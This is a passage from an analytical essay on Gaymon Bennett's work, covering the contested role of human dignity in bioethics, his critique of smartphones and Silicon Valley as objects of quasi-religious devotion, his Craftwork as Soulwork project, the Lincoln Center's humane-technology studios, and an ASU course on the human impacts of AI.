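The Council ran into difficulty applying dignity to living bodies. A diplomat can declare that people have dignity without explaining further, but a bioethics commission has to say whether an embryo has it, or which uses of a drug offend against it. People can then ask the commission to justify its answers, and dignity is no longer self-evident. Kass's successor, Edmund Pellegrino, almost immediately set out to specify what dignity meant. Emmerich takes this as an implicit rejection of the idea that it needs no explanation.

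The philosopher Ruth Macklin had called dignity "a useless concept", and other critics complained that people choose a policy first and then find that dignity requires it. Bennett replied that these critics had missed how much the idea of protection constrains people, because anyone who appeals to dignity has to present their policy as a way of protecting it. This is true, but the constraint is weak. By his own account, people have defended rights, health programmes and armed interventions as ways of protecting dignity. Both sides in a dispute over assisted dying can say they are protecting the patient's dignity, and Bennett's reply gives us no way to choose between them.

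### Does bioethics still need dignity?

In 2019 Bennett contributed a chapter to *Human Flourishing in an Age of Gene Editing*, an Oxford University Press collection. He called it "The Politics of Intrinsic Worth: Why Bioethics (Still) Needs Human Dignity", according to the Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict's *Beyond Secularization* (2023), a list of work by ASU scholars and their colleagues. The title defends the place of dignity in bioethics, whereas in *Technicians* he had written that the politics of dignity is less something to be for or against than a part of recent history to understand.

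The rest of the book is easier to reconcile with that title. Bennett wrote that dignity is arguably the basis of the only politics, religious or secular, with enough legitimacy to stand up to national sovereignty, capitalist expansion and scientific triumphalism. He also explained that bioethicists might want to appeal to dignity because people who manage health by averages can improve the figures while some patients suffer, and those patients need someone to object on grounds that hold however good the figures are. Gene editing could raise an acute form of this problem. A programme that removed a disease from a population might succeed by every statistical measure and still suggest to people who have the disease that they should not have been born.

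So Bennett could consistently hold that bioethics needs dignity and that Kass's Council failed to make it work. A workable version of dignity is harder to find in the book. On his account, the self-evident kind fails once people apply it to embryos and drugs. The older kind, which people earn by using their reason or cultivating their abilities, leaves out infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who are among those most in need of protection. His own early proposal, that dignity lies in the making of a just future, avoids both problems but offers little guidance on how to treat anyone now. His historical account gives much stronger support to the claim that something like dignity is needed than to any particular definition of it.

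### What reviewers made of it

Emmerich called the book "a sophisticated analysis" and recommended it to researchers working on dignity or the anthropology of ethics. He also warned that it is "not an easy text" and thought it unlikely to suit course reading lists. The warning is fair, because Bennett uses a great many technical terms, although he defines them. *Designing Human Practices* has the same problem. The preface, where he tells the story of Geron, is much easier to follow than the introduction and a better place to start.

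The two endorsements on the cover of Bennett's book are warmer, but they are weak evidence. James Faubion, a Rice University anthropologist from whom Bennett had borrowed one of his main terms, called it "an analytical powerhouse". Whitney Bauman of Florida International University, whom Bennett thanks in the acknowledgements as one of his theological friends, called it "very timely".

A more serious limitation is that Bennett worked mainly from official documents. He acknowledges this, describing his subject as the formal efforts to specify what dignity means and requires. Readers can learn more about how bishops and diplomats wanted the idea of dignity to be used than about how nurses or relief workers used it.

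Emmerich also offered an explanation of why dignity did better at the Vatican and the UN than in American bioethics. Bioethicists have to decide specific cases, so they need a concept that affects the outcome, and a word that everyone leaves undefined cannot do this. He suspected that Bennett would not go this far, but Bennett says nearly the same in his introduction, where he argues that tying dignity to specific interventions in the body undermines its self-evidence. The other two cases support both of them. The UN commission avoided the problem by not creating courts, and the Vatican ran into it once it had to rule on embryos.

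This explanation fits German law less well. The first article of Germany's 1949 constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and the country's constitutional court has used it to decide real disputes. In 2006, the court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner carrying innocent passengers. So the concept does not always fail when people have to decide cases with it. Who decides may matter more, since judges can build up precedents and end disputes, while Kass's Council could only give advice.

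## What did Bennett say and do about Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence?

Bennett wrote about people who wanted to protect human life from modern technology in *Technicians of Human Dignity*, and in his last years he also wrote about people who put their hopes in it. He collected technologists' stories, tried to bring spiritual exercises into laboratories, and helped to run a university ethics centre that set up a course on artificial intelligence (AI). Very little of what he is known to have said is about AI itself.

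### How a phone becomes a god

*Silicon Valley's Original Sin* (Bennett, 2018), an article for the Christian magazine Sojourners, begins with Steve Jobs unveiling the iPhone in January 2007. Bennett describes Jobs as a monk-like figure on a dark stage, "naming a new god".

Bennett accepted that nobody consciously believed a smartphone would save them, but he thought this made no difference. Citing *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, he wrote that technologies become gods "when we start investing our hope and identity in them". This is close to the old Christian idea of idolatry, in which people give the trust they owe to God to something they have made. On this view, how people live is much better evidence of what they worship than what they say they believe.

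He then described how people come to depend on their phones. At first they wanted conveniences such as music, maps and an easier way to reach friends, and few meant to become dependent. Later they found themselves picking up the phone in the morning "like a first cigarette of the day". By 2018 they had arranged their lives around it, while companies tracked their habits and made money from the data. Bennett wrote that we live as if digital connections were vital, and have made them vital by doing so. Once banks and employers assume that everyone carries a phone, for example, it is hard to go without one.

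He also quoted the environmental engineer Braden Allenby. Asked whether people would one day be wired directly into the internet, Allenby replied that at least half the people on any city street were looking at their phones, so they were already part of networks beyond their physical surroundings. To Bennett, they looked like people bowing their heads in prayer to "strange new gods".

Bennett's account of dependence is convincing without the theology. A secular critic could describe the same slide from convenience to dependence and object to the same surveillance. We also depend on sewers, but we don't put our hope or identity in them. To show that phones are gods, Bennett also needed evidence that people look to technology for things that others seek from religion. He had a continuing interest in identity. In *Being Transformed & Transferred through Technology*, he and Nasserzadeh discussed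 how technology shapes people's sense of who they are, and why people need physical places to keep them grounded.

### Is this only a metaphor?

A sceptic could say that Bennett was just using religious words for ordinary habits, since people bow their heads over newspapers too. If a god is anything in which we invest hope and identity, then football clubs and careers are also gods, and we learn nothing specific about Silicon Valley from the word.

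Bennett was writing an ethnography of "soul work", his term for the inner and spiritual work that he thought innovation requires. According to *Can innovation exist without soul work?*, ASU News' summary of a talk he gave in 2019, soul work requires a person "to embrace the shadow". The psychologist Carl Jung used "shadow" for the parts of ourselves we would rather not see, and Bennett probably meant something similar. He was also working on a documentary about innovators' regrets and hopes, "Valley of the Shadow", according to his biography at Worth. He wanted to know how the growing backlash against the technology industry had changed technologists' sense of where they had come from and where they were going.

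Regret is worth studying here. An engineer who regrets building an addictive product might call it a design mistake to fix in the next version, or might describe having believed in something, given years to it and lost faith. If many technologists talked about lost faith without prompting, the religious reading would explain something that habit and profit do not. However, Bennett brought the religious vocabulary to the project, so we would need the interviews to see who used it first, and the public descriptions of the project do not include them.

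The sociologist Carolyn Chen has stronger evidence. Over five years she spent time with technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed more than 100 people. She had expected a place without religion, but she told Ivan Natividad of UC Berkeley that it was one of the most religious places she had ever been. "Work is sacred to tech workers", she said, and their companies are the faith communities that give them meaning, purpose and belonging. A company that provides those things does much of what a congregation does, so the comparison is much more than a metaphor.

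Chen's findings, though, are about the people who make the technology, while Bennett's article is mostly about the people who use it. People can check their phones all day without finding them sacred, so the religious interpretation is much better supported for Silicon Valley's workers than for its customers.

ASU's religion scholars have continued this research. In April 2025 the Center for the Study of Religion and Conflict (2025) invited Chen to speak as part of its Spirituality and Public Life Initiative. Bennett's work on Silicon Valley helped inspire some of the initiative's activities, according to ASU News' obituary. The initiative's organisers reject the idea that spirituality is private and has no influence on society, according to the center's *Spirituality and Public Life*.

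### Biology as computing

Bennett found similar hopes among biologists. Bennett (2020) recounted three attempts to remake biology on the model of computing in *The Digital Sublime*, published in the journal *Angelaki*. The "sublime" in the title is the awe that people feel at something vast, in this case the promise of a data-driven, automated biology that would bring health, wealth and security.

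Before he brought Bennett into the BIOFAB, Drew Endy and two colleagues rewrote part of the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. They called this "refactoring", a programmer's word for tidying up code without changing what it does.

According to the article's abstract, the biotechnologists had to build the infrastructure for this vision and make it profitable, and they ran into trouble. Bennett argued that they were reproducing inside the organism a world already governed by algorithms and the demand for optimisation. He and Rabinow had already warned in 2007 against confusing optimisation with flourishing.

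He was more hopeful about what he called "blue-collar technologists", people at the laboratory bench who were recovering a feel for craft. Bennett thought biologists have to adjust to their cells much as a carpenter adjusts to the grain of the wood. Cells must be "coerced, cajoled, and enticed into playing along", since they do not simply carry out a program. He concluded that breakdowns in the digital vision left room for a more interesting kind of biotechnology.

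An enthusiast for digital biology could reply that biologists need craft only until they understand cells better, just as machines now replace skills that chemists once relied on. Bennett's argument is strongest if work with cells can never be fully automated. Three case studies cannot establish that, though they can show that the people doing the work in those years needed more skill and patience than the promises suggested.

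Bennett also helped lead Beyond Secularization, a research project with a strand called "The Digital". The project partly funded Hammang's graduate studies, and Hammang called the strand "very influential" on the writing of the dissertation *Placeless*.

### Craftwork as Soulwork

Bennett combined his interests in craft and soul work in "Craftwork as Soulwork", a pilot project for genetics researchers. He had been developing the idea since 2017, and the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on science and religion, began supporting it in the summer of 2021.

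The project started from a double bind that geneticists face. Society asks them to take responsibility for humanity's biological future, but also expects them to create and sell that future. Bennett's team thought religious communities had long experience of similar pressures. Monks in several traditions treat their daily work as a means of spiritual growth. Erica O'Neil, who directed the project with Bennett, gave the example of a Buddhist monk who progresses toward enlightenment by cooking for others. The team wanted to find out whether laboratory work could serve the same purpose for scientists, religious or not.

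They planned to spend two years with three laboratories. With the scientists and Gil Stafford, who ran a school of spiritual direction, they would choose techniques from Western and non-Western traditions and adapt them to the laboratory. They would then publish a free toolkit that other researchers could revise. The project was meant for geneticists, but ASU News' *ASU team receives John Templeton Foundation funding to explore relationship between science* describes all three lead scientists as neurobiologists. The Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Craftwork as Soulwork* lists one of them as a professor of neural engineering.

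This plan avoided two of the problems at SynBERC, because the scientists were partners in designing the exercises and a toolkit is something a laboratory can use. The foundation and the university describe the team's intentions but report no results, so it is hard to say whether the exercises helped anyone.

I expect a different problem, which is that the double bind comes from funders, universities and markets, while the exercises work on the individual scientist. A geneticist who finds more meaning at the bench may be better prepared to refuse a bad project, or she may just become more content with it. Chen's work gives some reason to worry about the second outcome. The flyer for her ASU talk describes how Silicon Valley reshapes spirituality to serve a "religion of peak productivity", and a laboratory director could put Bennett's toolkit to the same use. In *Valley of Shadow*, a podcast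 episode about genomics companies, Sheehy reports that many bioethicists already see a mixture of New Age spirituality and "go fast and break things" in that industry.

### Humane technology at the Lincoln Center

Bennett became associate director of ASU's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics in 2020, under a new director, Elizabeth Langland. The two had begun working together at a 2019 symposium in Washington on "humane technology", a term the centre came to use for technology that serves human life and relationships.

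Their main method was the design studio, a kind of structured workshop. ASU News' *New direction of Lincoln Center brings co-creative research on humane technology* describes the studios of early 2021, where academics, technologists and others discussed problems that the pandemic had made worse, such as screen addiction, exhaustion from video calls, misinformation and lost intimacy. ASU professor Katina Michael hosted two sessions on the future of work. Emory University bioethicist Rosemarie Garland-Thomson hosted two on disability, bodies and work, where many people reported neck and back pain from working at home.

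Participants began with their own experiences, looked for what these had in common, and then wrote questions that started with "How might we". One was "How might we design work that leads us to community?" The organisers planned the sessions down to the minute, which impressed Michael.

These questions are a modest result. They leave open who would make the change and what those people would have to give up. At SynBERC, Bennett had struggled to get scientists to examine habits they were happy with, whereas people came to the studios to reflect. He met far less resistance there, but presumably few of the participants had much control over the products that were exhausting them.

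In 2022 the centre turned the conversations into a deck of cards, called the Humane Technology Tarot Deck and later the Human Tech Oracle Deck. Bennett said the group had felt torn between wanting a tangible result and valuing the open-ended talk, so they looked for something with "structure and orientation, but also openness, inventiveness and creativity". ASU News' *On healing and tools for mending* reports that participants met in person for the first time that November and designed exercises with the cards. Some exercises were for people trying to work out how to care for others and accept care themselves, and others were for people who had lost trust in institutions and wanted support from a community. The designers tested their prototypes with a group of users and collected suggestions for improving them.

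The university named Bennett director in 2023, but illness kept him from taking up the post. In ASU News' announcement he criticised the humanities' attachment to the "lone genius", much as Rabinow's circle had criticised the individual project in anthropology. He did not object to specialisation itself, but thought it became a weakness when it stopped scholars from working inventively with others. Learning to work differently, he said, meant "the very pleasurable work of undoing those habits". He also discussed his plans on the Phoenix radio station KJZZ. Fronteras Desk's *New director of ASU's Lincoln Center is focusing on more ethical technology* introduced the interview by noting that "humane technology" and "ethical innovation" might sound like contradictions in such a lucrative industry.

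### The course on AI

Bennett's most direct involvement with AI was an undergraduate course, Human Impacts of Artificial Intelligence, which ASU offered in fall 2023 with him and O'Neil as instructors. It came out of a programme that the National Humanities Center began with Google in 2021. The Center's *Responsible AI Project (2021–2024)* describes how 23 academics from 15 institutions developed courses on responsible AI, starting at a week-long institute in summer 2022.

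The ASU students were to use AI tools, identify where algorithms were already shaping their lives, and research the effects in their communities. The syllabus covered ethics, culture, politics and the economy. In ASU News (2023), O'Neil said that machine learning had entered daily life "in really innocuous ways" and that students needed to learn to notice it. She also thought that teaching these skills only to advanced science and engineering students would shut many people out of decisions about the technology.

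O'Neil's point about innocuous uses is close to Bennett's account of the smartphone, but the course is not a reliable guide to his views. This is because they developed the curriculum together for more than a year, partly from topics that undergraduate researchers had identified, and the university's announcement quotes only her.

In his known statements about technology, Bennett discusses culture, dependence and how people practise ethics. He gives no view in them on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, or on whether AI could cause human extinction. His argument about phones would extend easily to chatbots that people consult about their work, health and relationships, but he is not known to have made that connection. ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year when he died in February 2024.

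Colleagues continued the teaching. In April 2024 the National Humanities Center chose ASU for a second round of the programme, again funded by Google, in which universities would develop courses with community colleges or minority-serving institutions for the 2025–26 academic year. The Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Responsible AI Curriculum* names O'Neil and Sarah Florini, who became interim director of the centre, as leaders of ASU's part. In its announcement, the National Humanities Center (2024) named Mesa Community College as ASU's partner, but its *Responsible AI Project (2024–2026)* lists Chandler-Gilbert Community College, so the partner may have changed.

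ASU News' *National Humanities Center renews partnership with Lincoln Center for responsible AI research* (2024) promised students material developed "in direct collaboration with leading experts and technologists at Google". There is no sign that Google interfered with the courses, and students can benefit from hearing how engineers think. But Google sells AI, and a course on AI's harms needs teachers who are free to criticise the sponsor. Myskja and colleagues' argument for keeping some independent scrutiny alongside the embedded kind applies here too.

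The Lincoln Center also set up two working groups in 2024, on the ethics of AI and on its sustainability. O'Neil asked whether people in the Southwest wanted to use their drinking water to cool data centres just to avoid summarising meeting notes. In 2025 eight ASU scholars connected to the ethics group published a white paper on AI literacy, "Escaping Flatland", named after Edwin Abbott's novella. It argues that students need to know when and why to use AI as well as how. One of the eight, Nicholas Proferes, told ASU News (*"Escaping Flatland"*, 2025) that AI should not stand in for a human voice when someone is counselling a friend. Another, Michael Stancliff, warned that students who use AI mainly to finish assignments faster risk "cognitive laziness" and may miss out on skills they would have gained by writing. Bennett did not co-write the paper, but he had made a similar complaint about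 the phone.
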